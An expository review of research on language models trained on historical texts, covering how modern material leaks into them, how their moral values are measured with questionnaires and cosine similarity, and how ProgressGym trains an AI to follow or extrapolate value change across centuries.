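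They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, passages from books of those years, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They had trained a smaller model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a passage was published. They compared its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations with its estimates for real passages, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when GPT-4o was given one example and 0.350 when it was given twenty, so extra examples did not help. The smaller model dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century.

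Underwood and colleagues also trained a small model, GPT-1914, from scratch on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. Its divergence was only 0.006, but its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper modern model, on about two thousand passages from the period, and its divergence was even lower, at 0.002. Fine-tuning solved the problem by this test, but the judge could only guess dates and probably relied on superficial features of style.

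For a harder test, they picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. In one, Alsace is part of Germany. In another, beriberi, which is really a vitamin deficiency, is a fungal disease. A third describes sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of an airless world. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions left out of its training.

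Three experts first judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this hard, often had to look things up, and agreed only moderately. One difficulty was deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Underwood and colleagues then gave a new group of experts four unlabelled answers to each question and asked them to pick the one that really came from the period.

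| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the authentic passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Prose from 1905–1914 | not included | 56% |

If the experts had been guessing, they would have picked each source 25 percent of the time. The fine-tuned model fooled them fairly often, but they still chose the authentic passage almost twice as often as the model's answer. Even the 64 percent for GPT-4o probably overstates its performance, because it does not account for remarks that a person in 1914 would not make, such as being "not familiar with" something "as of 1914". Such disclaimers appeared in up to a fifth of the answers, depending on the model.

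Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period texts. Their evidence that other methods fall short is stronger than their evidence that pretraining works, because GPT-1914, which was pretrained on period texts, was not included in either test with human experts. The study also doesn't directly test ProgressGym's method. The fine-tuning in the expert tests used about 200 passages and cost $29.50, while Qiu and colleagues trained on gigabytes of text. But Qiu and colleagues were also trying to simulate much earlier periods, starting from a base model trained on far more material about 1914 than about 1350.

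### Models that have read only old texts

The AI researcher Owain Evans has called a model trained only on text up to a certain date a "vintage" model. In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, he suggested testing forecasting by asking a model trained on text up to 2019 about the pandemic, or seeing whether one trained on text up to 1600 could arrive at Newton's laws. He also wanted to use such models to simulate conversations with people from 1700, although only certain groups left many diaries. Evans doubted that anyone could eliminate leakage of later information, because people's later interests affect what they keep from the past, but he thought a very low level would be good enough.

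Several teams have since built vintage models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918, surveys much of this work. Four of these teams' models show the range of methods.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
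| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion Chinese characters | 1840 |

A training cutoff sets only the latest date of a model's texts. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) points out that talkie-1930 is not a model of the year 1930, because its training data also included older texts. TypewriterLM's texts go back to 1700 and come mostly from the nineteenth century. ProgressGym requires narrower models that each represent a single century.

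Göttlich and colleagues named Ranke-4B after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to describe the past as it actually was. They pretrain and fine-tune the model only on texts from before its cutoff. In an online discussion (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), vintermann worried about leakage because Google Books so often has dates wrong. DGoettlich, one of the developers, replied that they drop documents with doubtful dates and use the latest date when a document has several possible ones. ProgressGym takes the middle date, which is less cautious because the text may well be later. The Ranke team also checks during training that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it. They describe no specific leak, which may reflect either good filtering or limited testing.

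The talkie team wrote a program that looks for short sequences of words that don't fit a document's supposed date, and used it to reject whole documents, but it missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also produces details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues mention two likely sources of such leaks, which are modern documents with the wrong date and old books with a modern introduction or footnotes.

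For instruction training, Levine and colleagues drew questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. This was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so they had it answer further prompts, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and applied DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They finished with more training on conversations between talkie and another Claude model. They admit that this training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less authentic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after it. The problem is more serious for research on values. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, but if it also tended to prefer answers that suit modern moral taste, the training would have rewarded those too.

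The project produced a useful modern "twin" of talkie. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on modern text. If the two models give different answers, a likely reason is the difference in their training texts. The twin is a base model, so the fair comparison is with talkie before its instruction training.

### Leaks that survive careful filtering

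Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern material out of every stage of building TypewriterLM. Almost all of its training text comes from Harvard's library, and they removed ownership stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They also built a new tokenizer, which splits text into words and parts of words, so that the model's vocabulary would come from the period.

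TypewriterLM's instruction training is the strictest of the four. Its developers argue that filtering out modern facts, as ProgressGym does, is not enough, because modern language carries modern associations. Every answer in the training data therefore comes from a passage written before 1913, and can contain only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote most of the questions for a smaller set of about 1,000 examples, and people then checked them. For a larger set of 287,860, the developers trained TypewriterLM itself to write the questions. The exchanges are still somewhat artificial because, as Underwood and colleagues observe, no authentic conversation exists between a twenty-first-century questioner and somebody from 1914.

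Even so, TypewriterLM generated statements that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 and that a conference in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919. An earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the answers about Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act to how libraries catalogue serials. A catalogue may date a long-running publication to the year it began, so a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* from after the First World War had entered the corpus under 1882, and the Journal of the House of Representatives, which discussed the Civil Rights Act, under 1789.

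They then tested several historical models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, asking each model to explain the event and give its year. Under the more generous of two marking schemes, talkie gave correct information about 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff and 53 percent of those before it. For the version of TypewriterLM with the larger instruction set, the figures were 0.6 percent and 20 percent. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leakage, but it gave correct information about only 0.5 percent of earlier events. A model that can't reproduce most of its intended training data will also fail to reproduce most of the later material included by accident, so the true amount of leakage is probably higher than the test shows.

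Luo and colleagues add that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in and would be difficult to detect. Such a leak matters more for a study of moral change than a stray fact about Czechoslovakia. A name or a year can show that a fact dates from after 1913, but an attitude toward servants or divorce might come from 1910 or 1960, and some people held it in both years.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) faced an even harder dating problem with Classical Chinese. The large public collections of old Chinese texts have no publication dates, many of the books are modern editions with modern notes, and the written language changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks like one from 1790. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, but the program wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting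 corpus mostly stopped in 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it supplied the next one, which began in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by title, catalogue category, length and opening characters. This use of a modern model is safer than ProgressGym's cleaning step because Claude wrote none of the training text. Liu also used rules to delete books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, modern publishers or modern scholars. Liu then searched for signs of later writing that the rules had not used, and found at least four books that probably date from after 1840 and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests of the finished model would have revealed this material.

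Liu also compared the model's surprise at later histories of China with a modern model's, where surprise means how low a probability a model gives to the actual words. The gap grows gradually for events after the 1770s and faster from the 1820s, because the court chronicles that make up most of the training text on the Qing dynasty stop in 1820. Liu therefore places the model's real cutoff closer to 1820 than to 1840. In an experiment with smaller models, adding later court records and other late books, which made up 2.7 percent of the text, removed about half of the extra surprise at events after 1840. A small amount of late text can evidently have a large effect if it covers the subject of the test. Lüshi-1840 has had no instruction training, so it can continue a passage but can't answer a questionnaire.

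### Too little text for the early centuries

Training from scratch still gives a cleaner boundary than further training of a modern model. The leaks in talkie and TypewriterLM are accidental, and better catalogues and filters can reduce them, while a ProgressGym model for 1350 starts from a model already trained on modern internet text. The obstacle to training from scratch is the shortage of historical text. Computing can be inexpensive. Underwood and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-1914 at $1,440, and Lüshi-1840 took 21 hours to train on a single processor.

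All of Early English Books Online, as ProgressGym uses it, contains about seven billion characters, or somewhat under two billion tokens. TypewriterLM had roughly thirty times as much text, and talkie about 150 times as much. There is far less text from before printing. The supply keeps growing for recent periods, but this doesn't help with the Middle Ages. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, and Eben English (2026), in *Historical newspapers dataset released*, announced another 16 billion tokens of newspapers from 1795 to 1930. The written record is larger in Chinese, but Liu describes another developer who trained a very small model on texts from before 1424 and later found that 19 percent of the documents contained editorial material from the eighteenth century.

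Evans suggests expanding a small corpus by training a weaker model only on texts from the period, uncontaminated by later material, and having it paraphrase them. This would give a larger model more text to train on and might make it more fluent, but the paraphrases would contain only the opinions in the original texts. Evans also suggests labelling every document with its date and training one model on all of them, so that a user can ask for answers from a given year. Training on later texts could make the model more fluent when it answers for earlier centuries, but those answers might also reflect later attitudes.

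His proposal to save money by training in chronological order might suit ProgressGym better. A developer would train a model on everything up to 1500, save a copy, then continue one century at a time, saving a copy after each. Each century's model would then inherit only from earlier centuries, as people do. But the first copies would be trained on the least text, and might be too weak to answer questions about morality.

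Researchers no longer need a modern base model for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but they probably still need one for the thirteenth to the sixteenth if they want a model that can hold a conversation in English. They could at least estimate how far a modern base shifts a model's answers toward the present by building nineteenth-century models with and without one, since that century has enough text for both, and comparing the answers. The shift is likely to be larger in a thirteenth-century model, which has much less period text to offset the same modern training.

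## Measuring a model's values and checking that they belong to its period

Nobody can read a model's values directly from its parameters. Qiu and colleagues concede in their conference slides that it is debatable whether language models explicitly represent values at all. They rely on the weaker claim that models trained on different data behave in ways that people associate with different values. To measure this behaviour, they give every model the same moral questionnaire and compare the answers.

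The comparison can go wrong in two ways. The questionnaire may measure how a model tends to answer multiple-choice questions in general, rather than its moral leanings. Or the leanings may be real but come from the modern internet text that Llama 3 was trained on long before any medieval text.

### From one question to nineteen numbers

The questionnaire starts from 1,868 questions from three collections. MoralChoice, which researchers wrote to test language models, supplies dilemmas with no obvious right answer. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from psychology, measures how much considerations such as harm, loyalty or purity count in someone's moral judgments. The Integrated Worldview Framework sorts people by their worldview. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove questions that depend on knowledge of a particular period. They then added rewordings and had a language model write similar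 questions, bringing the total to 5,104. The questions cover nineteen dimensions in four groups.

| Group | Dimensions | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Basic morality | Not killing, not causing pain, not disabling, not taking away freedom, not taking away pleasure | The model tends to keep this rule when it conflicts with another |
| Social morality | Not deceiving, not cheating, keeping promises, obeying the law, doing one's duty | The model tends to keep this rule when it conflicts with another |
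| Values | Care, loyalty to the group, fairness, respect for authority, purity | The model gives this consideration weight |
| Views | Traditional, modern, post-modern, integrated | The model leans toward this outlook |

The worldview questions offer four answers, one for each outlook, and the model selects the most and least preferred. In the question about the origin of the universe, for example, the traditional answer refers to God's purposeful creation, the modern one to a mechanical universe driven by chance, and the post-modern one treats the discovery as one more of humanity's many stories. Most other questions offer two answers.

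One of the loyalty questions asks whether the model agrees that "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". The program puts this question to the model in several forms, because a change of wording can change a model's answer. For each form it estimates the probability that the model agrees. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for three forms with equal weight, which gives an average of 0.7. Each question also has a label made up of nineteen ones and zeros, which marks the dimensions it concerns. This one has a 1 for loyalty and 0 for everything else, so the program adds 0.7 to the model's loyalty entry and leaves the other eighteen alone. When it has gone through all the questions, the nineteen entries form the model's value vector. In symbols,

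φ(s) = Σₓ m(x) · Lₓ

where s is the model, m(x) is its average probability of choosing the marked answer to question x, and Lₓ is the question's label. The printed formula adds up the contributions without dividing by the number of questions. Qiu and colleagues describe the entries as likelihoods, so their code presumably divides at some point. If it doesn't, the dimensions with the most questions count for the most in every later comparison.

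The questions are also less timeless than intended. A medieval friar would have had views on obedience to his order, but "team player" would have meant nothing to him, and he probably would not have seen self-expression as a competing good. Another question is about a university student who missed a graded assignment and could lie to the professor about a family tragedy. Thirteenth-century universities did not give graded assignments. When a question has no counterpart in the texts of a model's century, the model still has to produce an answer, most likely from the modern text it was trained on first. Such questions will make the centuries look more alike than they were.

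### How similar is 0.81?

ProgressGym compares two value vectors by their cosine similarity. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

Two societies can rank values in opposite order and still have a high cosine similarity. Suppose one society scores (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) on loyalty, fairness and purity, and the other scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.7). Multiplying their scores on each value and adding the products gives 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.67. Each vector has a length of √0.83, so the cosine similarity is 0.67 / 0.83, or about 0.81. A reader who saw only that number would probably conclude that the two societies largely agreed.

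The number is high because value vectors have no negative entries, so two of them can never point in opposite directions and the lowest possible score is 0 instead of −1. In practice scores rarely get near 0. Even unrelated pairs of nineteen-entry vectors, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1, would have an average similarity of about 0.75.

With nineteen dimensions, a large change in one of them is even easier to miss. A society could score 0.5 on eighteen dimensions in both of two centuries while its score for not taking away people's freedom fell from 0.9 to 0.1. It might have taken up slavery, but its similarity to its earlier self would still be 0.94.

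A simple remedy is to subtract a typical score from each entry before comparing. If 0.5 is typical, the first two societies become (0.2, 0, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0, 0.2), and their similarity drops to −1. Comparing the centuries one dimension at a time would be better still, since it would also show which values had changed.

### What the nine models' answers show

Qiu and colleagues gave the questionnaire to their first set of models and compared every century with every other. On the worldview questions, similarity mostly fell as the centuries got further apart. On the moral foundations, similarity stayed high between all centuries. The researchers suggest this is because some basic parts of morality have hardly changed throughout history.

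This may be true, since probably every society has valued loyalty and looking after the weak. But the same pattern would appear if the historical texts had barely affected how the models answer these questions. All nine models started from the same Llama 3 model and learned to answer questions from the same modern exchanges, so they should agree wherever training on old texts made little difference. That training may well have shifted the answers to the worldview questions first, because those questions mention God, science and chance, and old texts differ most obviously from new ones on such subjects.

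The explanation of the worldview result is also hard to test. Qiu and colleagues write that values change gradually but may also recur or shift drastically, probably because of notable historical events. This account fits both gradual change and any exception to it. The explanation would have been more convincing if they had named the events in advance and predicted which centuries would stand out.

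Qiu and colleagues concluded from these answers that the first models reflect historical trends only weakly. When they tested the second set, they also gave the questionnaire to a control, the standard instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has had no extra training on historical texts. If the historical training worked, the models for early centuries should differ clearly from the control, and the difference should shrink toward the twenty-first century. If the thirteenth-century model is about as close to the control as the twenty-first-century model is, the training has had little effect on the measured values.

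Qiu and colleagues present this comparison in three charts and draw no conclusion from it in the text. The charts use a rescaled version of cosine similarity, so readers can't compare them directly with the charts for the first set to see whether the new models are better.

The control, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, is also not quite right, because Meta trained it to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The historical models learned to answer questions from exchanges chosen to be neutral about values. A difference between them and the control could therefore come from the old texts or from Meta's training. To separate the two, someone would need to train the plain Llama 3 model on the same neutral exchanges but not on the historical texts. A tenth model trained on a random mixture of texts from all nine centuries would also help, since any further training can change a model's answers,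 whatever the date of the texts.

### Scoring the texts instead of the models

Qiu and colleagues calculated scores for religion, democracy and other themes directly from the texts in the corpus, so the scores don't depend on how well any model represents a century's views. The oldest way to do this is to count words from a list, such as "duty" or "sin", but the counts become unreliable when words change meaning, as "honesty" has. Qiu and colleagues used embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that a language model assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

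The five themes are religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress, and uncertainty avoidance (a dislike of ambiguity and the unknown). To extend GPT-4's ratings to the whole corpus, Qiu and colleagues used a support vector regression, a statistical model that predicted the ratings from the embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose it because it did better than two simpler methods.

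They fitted the statistical model to 80 percent of the rated passages and tested it on the other 20 percent. They measured fit with R², which is 1 if the predictions match GPT-4's ratings perfectly, 0 if they are only as accurate as predicting the average rating for every passage, and negative if they are less accurate than that.

| Theme | R² on fitted passages | R² on test passages | Centuries with a negative R² |
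|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.75 | 19th (−0.05), 21st (−0.20) |
| Liberalism | 0.77 | 0.62 | 13th (−0.29), 14th (−0.28) |
| Expectation of progress | 0.73 | 0.54 | None |
| Democracy | 0.72 | 0.46 | None |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.62 | 0.34 | 13th (−0.41) |

Religion is the easiest theme to recognise, probably because religious writing has a distinctive vocabulary. For uncertainty avoidance, the embeddings predict only about a third of the variation in GPT-4's ratings, so a trend line based on these predictions deserves little trust.

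Five of the forty-five combinations of theme and century have a negative R². Qiu and colleagues say this is expected with time-series data, in which observations are not independent. The scores may also vary too little. If nearly all thirteenth-century passages score close to zero for liberalism, there is almost no variation to predict, and even small errors will produce a negative R², though the average for the century could still be about right. We can't tell from the figures alone whether this happened or the predictions were bad.

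R² only measures agreement with GPT-4, so a good fit would not show that GPT-4's ratings are right. "Liberalism" did not exist as a political idea in 1250, so a rating for that year depends on what a modern model classifies as an early form of it. Historians could rate a few hundred of the same passages without seeing GPT-4's ratings, which would at least show how far specialists agree with GPT-4.

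The text scores are useful mainly as a check on the models. If religion declines in the texts after the seventeenth century but the models' traditional outlook does not, training has probably failed to pass the change on to the models. If both decline, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores and the models come from the same corpus and would both be affected by its shift from sermons to statutes.

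### Errors in yes-or-no answers

A test of whether a model approves of something should also ask whether the model opposes it. A model with a settled view will answer yes to one question and no to the other, but models often give the same answer to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigates why. A simple yes combines the moral verdict, the word "yes", and the option's position in the list. Huang varied these separately over 1.35 million trials, with twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations.

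Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, but not always the same one. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever option came last, although some of its answers were missing from the calculation. Its answers hardly depended on whether the verdict was affirmative. By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, yet it would have passed the usual test, in which researchers flip the question and compare the answers. Changing the order of the options or replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't remove a bias toward affirming.

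These biases matter most when a model is close to undecided, because a model with a firm view of a dilemma will give the same answer however the question is put. ProgressGym deliberately chose ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, where the form of the question is likely to have the most influence. Rewording the questions, as Qiu and colleagues did, reduces errors that vary with the wording, but it would not remove a general tendency to agree. In the questions that a language model wrote for ProgressGym, the first answer always represents taking the value seriously, and the second represents not doing so. A model that tends to agree could therefore score high on loyalty, purity and authority at once. Detecting this would require reversed questions, such as whether expressing oneself is more important than being a team player.

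If the models for all nine centuries inherited the same bias from Llama 3, they would look more similar than they are. The error could be worse if training on old texts changed the bias. For example, a model that became worse at following instructions might agree more often, which would look like a change in its values. The size of these errors in ProgressGym's models is unknown because Huang did not test those models.

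Huang also found two better ways to ask. When the models rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their positions were fairly stable across 24 versions of the question. When they stated a decision in their own words, they committed to one side in 97.5 percent of answers. Two families of judge models classified these decisions and agreed 99.3 percent of the time. The decisions correlated well with the numerical ratings, with a median of 0.87 across configurations. Free-form answers would suit historical models too, because a model could reject the terms of a modern question. But someone would have to interpret a fourteenth-century answer, and a modern judge model might read modern assumptions into it.

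Averaging many answers into one number per value can create its own problems. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short stories in which people violate different moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. They wanted to know whether the choices were transitive. A model that considers cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect should also consider cruelty worse than disrespect. If it doesn't, no ranking of values can describe its choices.

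Each model received twelve sets of stories, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets across all models, the model's choices followed a single ranking more often than not. They did so at least nine times in ten in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it almost reversed Grok's ranking.

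When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models now had orderly rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like those of most people. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set.

A value vector is an average of this kind over many more questions. Averaging is reasonable if the goal is to cancel out order effects, and Wasson and colleagues note that people's choices also reverse with framing and order. They also used versions of the models that did not reason before answering, which may have made the models' choices less consistent. Still, a stable average does not show that a model has stable priorities. ProgressGym would be more informative if it reported how much each entry varies between wordings. A difference of 0.05 between two centuries means little if rewording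 the questions changes the same entry by 0.2.

### What a conversation with 1930 can establish

Even a perfect questionnaire would measure a model's values without showing whether they belong to the model's period. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives four requirements that a study with a historical model should meet.

The first is historical grounding, which requires researchers to report which texts the model was trained on and not to claim that it represents people who left no texts. The second is temporal integrity. The cutoff has to apply to everything participants use, including prompts and safety filters, and questioning the model is not a sufficient test of this. The third, interaction specification, requires researchers to report how they chose the questions and answers, because selective choices can produce the contrast between past and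 present that the study reports. The last is comparative attribution. If the historical model differs from the control in anything besides its cutoff, such as style or ability, researchers can't attribute the result to the cutoff alone.

ProgressGym's models fail the second requirement because they are built on Llama 3. Talkie, the model trained on texts from before 1931, comes much closer to meeting it. Yakura and colleagues used talkie to see whether talking to it would change people's beliefs about the past.

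The belief they chose is the illusion of moral decline. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert reported in 2023 that people consistently think others are less kind, honest and good today than they used to be. Yet in surveys over the years, people's ratings of the morality of those around them have stayed about the same. Experiments suggest that cooperation between strangers in the United States has increased. These findings complicate the story of decline and any simple story of progress, because everyday kindness and honesty may stay level while laws and opinions about slavery or women's rights change enormously.

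Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain, registered their plan in advance, and randomly assigned 121 people to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated on a seven-point scale how much people today value being kind, honest, nice and good, and how much people did 20 and 100 years ago. They also rated how well people in each period lived up to these values. They learned which model they had been assigned only after giving these ratings.

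After a short conversation with the model, each participant tried to predict how it would complete four sentences. One was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both, and the participant had to supply a judgment and a reason. Participants had up to three attempts at each sentence, and a judge model scored every attempt. They then talked with the model again and repeated the ratings. The median session lasted 22 minutes.

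| Average rating of how much people valued being good | talkie, before | talkie, after | GPT-5.5, before | GPT-5.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| People 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Today minus 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

In the talkie group, the perceived decline over a century disappeared. The gap between past and present changed by 0.87 points, compared with 0.08 in the GPT-5.5 group. The difference of 0.79 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) is 0.56 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The difference was smaller for how well people lived up to their values, at 0.61 points, or 0.39 standard deviations. The share of participants who thought people value goodness less today than a century ago fell from 61 to 41 percent in the talkie group and from 54 to 50 percent in the GPT-5.5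 group.

Nearly all of the change came from a lower opinion of the past, since ratings of people today did not move significantly. Participants who had talked to talkie agreed more strongly that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but they were hardly more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values. How much their beliefs changed did not measurably depend on how well they predicted the model's answers.

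The trial shows convincingly that the whole experience changed people's ratings within one session. It is less clear that the change corrected a mistake. The twelve sentences that Yakura and colleagues drew on dealt with subjects such as marriage between races, homosexuality and hitting children, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. In the free conversations, participants also asked talkie about women's rights and racial equality. They may have lowered their ratings of how kind and honest people were in 1930 because they disliked that period's views on race and sex. The average ended up close to "no change", which happens to agree with the surveys, but harsher sentences might have pushed it lower and milder ones left it higher.

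The use of GPT-5.5 as the control raises further doubts. Participants in the talkie group knew that they were talking to a model of the past, and this alone may have led them to reconsider it. GPT-5.5 is also much larger and more fluent than talkie. It refused to take sides in 94 of 300 early trials, so the researchers restricted it to a choice between two verdicts. They acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of the differences between the groups, not the effect of the cutoff alone, and suggest using talkie's modern twin as the control instead. They also don't know whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

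None of this shows what people in 1930 believed. Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and others preserved, which over-represents those with education and connections. Many of Talkie's texts also date from long before 1930, so its completions about working wives may partly reflect attitudes from 1880. For each sentence, the researchers drew 25 random completions and one more as a fixed point of comparison, then picked one that was coherent and possible to guess. They generally followed the majority verdict, but the completions were split on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, and a participant who saw one confident answer would not have known this.

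Only a rough comparison with real opinion was possible. Eight of the twelve sentences came from old Gallup questions with published results, and talkie took the majority's side on five of them. Tossing a coin for each would get at least five right more than a third of the time. The 1962 abortion poll asked about a specific case, while the sentence was general, and leaving it out makes the result five of seven. The polls were also taken after talkie's cutoff, some of them decades after, and opinion may have changed in between. Eight questions are too few to show whether the model matches its period.

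No polls exist for earlier centuries, so researchers have to test a model against writing it has not seen. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and checking it against what the person wrote later. ProgressGym could use a similar test for whole centuries. Its developers could hold back some sermons and pamphlets from the 1640s, remove obvious clues to their date, and check whether the seventeenth-century model assigns their moral arguments a higher probability than the sixteenth- and eighteenth-century models do.

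## Updating an AI by following or extrapolating human values

The questionnaire that measures a historical model's values can also be used to train an AI to adopt them. ProgressGym takes an AI through the nine centuries in order. In each century, the AI asks the human proxy model moral questions, and an algorithm retrains the AI on the answers. The algorithm can train the AI toward that century's values or toward a forecast of later ones.

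### The decision problem in symbols

Qiu and colleagues define the problem by six components, (S, A, T, Ω, O, U).

| Symbol | General meaning | In ProgressGym |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of human values, which the AI can't see | Possible parameter settings of a human proxy model |
| A | Actions open to the AI | Any text the AI could send to the proxy |
| Ω | Observations the AI could make | Any text the proxy could send back |
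| O | Probability of each observation, given the values and the action | Probability that the proxy gives that reply |
| T | Rule for how values change between steps | One century per step; the rule depends on the test |
| U | Measure of success over the whole course of events | Depends on the test |

Each step then has three parts, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

s₍ₙ₊₁₎ ~ T(· | sₙ, aₙ)
a₍ₙ₊₁₎ ~ Π(· | ω₀, …, ωₙ; θₙ)
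ω₍ₙ₊₁₎ ~ O(· | s₍ₙ₊₁₎, a₍ₙ₊₁₎)

Human values s change, possibly in response to the AI's last action. The AI, with parameters θ, chooses an action based on all the answers so far. The human proxy then replies.

In PG-Follow and PG-Predict, the AI's actions have no effect on T. Human values move to those of the next century's proxy model whatever the AI says, so the AI only has to keep up with the changes or forecast them. PG-Coevolve is the only test in which the AI can change the simulated people.

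The conference slides define the AI's action as a choice of its own values, which fits the tests better than the paper's definition. U is defined to depend only on human values and the AI's actions, but PG-Follow and PG-Predict score the AI's parameters, which are neither under the paper's definition. Under the slides' definition, the parameters are the action, and the questions only serve to find out what people think before choosing.

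According to the documentation of the released code, PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, the algorithm first queries the proxy for the current century and updates the AI. The program that runs the test then evaluates the updated AI and moves the clock forward.

### Lifelong algorithms

Each question has two possible answers, and the proxy's choice is labeled +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The questions and answers are the same in every century, so each question's history is a sequence of up to nine labels. The questions come from the same published collection as those used to measure value vectors, so a good score may partly reflect training on similar questions.

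A lifelong algorithm retrains the AI on the newest labels at every step, because a model trained only once will fall behind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which the AI's behaviour went wrong because preferences shifted while the reward model stayed fixed.

Let f be any standard method, such as RLHF or DPO, that takes a model and a set of labels and returns a retrained model. The two variants are

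iterative: θ₍ₙ₊₁₎ = f(θₙ, ωₙ)
independent: θ₍ₙ₊₁₎ = f(θ₁, ωₙ)

The iterative variant continues from the latest model, while the independent variant goes back to the original model each time. (The paper's formula for the iterative variant has an index one lower, apparently by mistake, since its pseudocode continues from the latest model.)

An iterative AI may keep traces of earlier centuries, and repeated training can destroy its ability to follow instructions. An independent algorithm avoids both problems by starting afresh, but it has to change the model more at once. According to PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, the AI by default begins as a copy of the test's initial human model. In the twentieth century, an independent algorithm would therefore have to turn a thirteenth-century model into a modern one in a single round of training.

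Neither variant tries to get ahead of the people it learns from.

### Extrapolating the labels

An extrapolative algorithm predicts the labels of a later century and trains the AI on them. It has two settings: K, the number of centuries ahead it predicts, and M, the order of the curve it uses to extrapolate from the past. Qiu and colleagues tried K = M = 1 and K = M = 2.

With K = M = 1, the forecast extends a straight line through the last two labels. If wₙ is the current label, the forecast adds the latest change to it again:

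wₙ + (wₙ − w₍ₙ₋₁₎) = 2wₙ − w₍ₙ₋₁₎

With K = M = 2, the forecast extends a parabola through the last three labels to a point two centuries ahead:

3w₍ₙ₋₂₎ − 8w₍ₙ₋₁₎ + 6wₙ

Suppose that +1 means "slavery is wrong", −1 means "slavery is acceptable", and the last three labels are −1, +1, +1. The label rose by 2 and then by 0, so the change decreased by 2. On a parabola, the change keeps decreasing by 2 each century, so the label falls by 2 in the next century, to −1, and by 4 in the one after, to −5. The formula gives the same result: −3 − 8 + 6 = −5.

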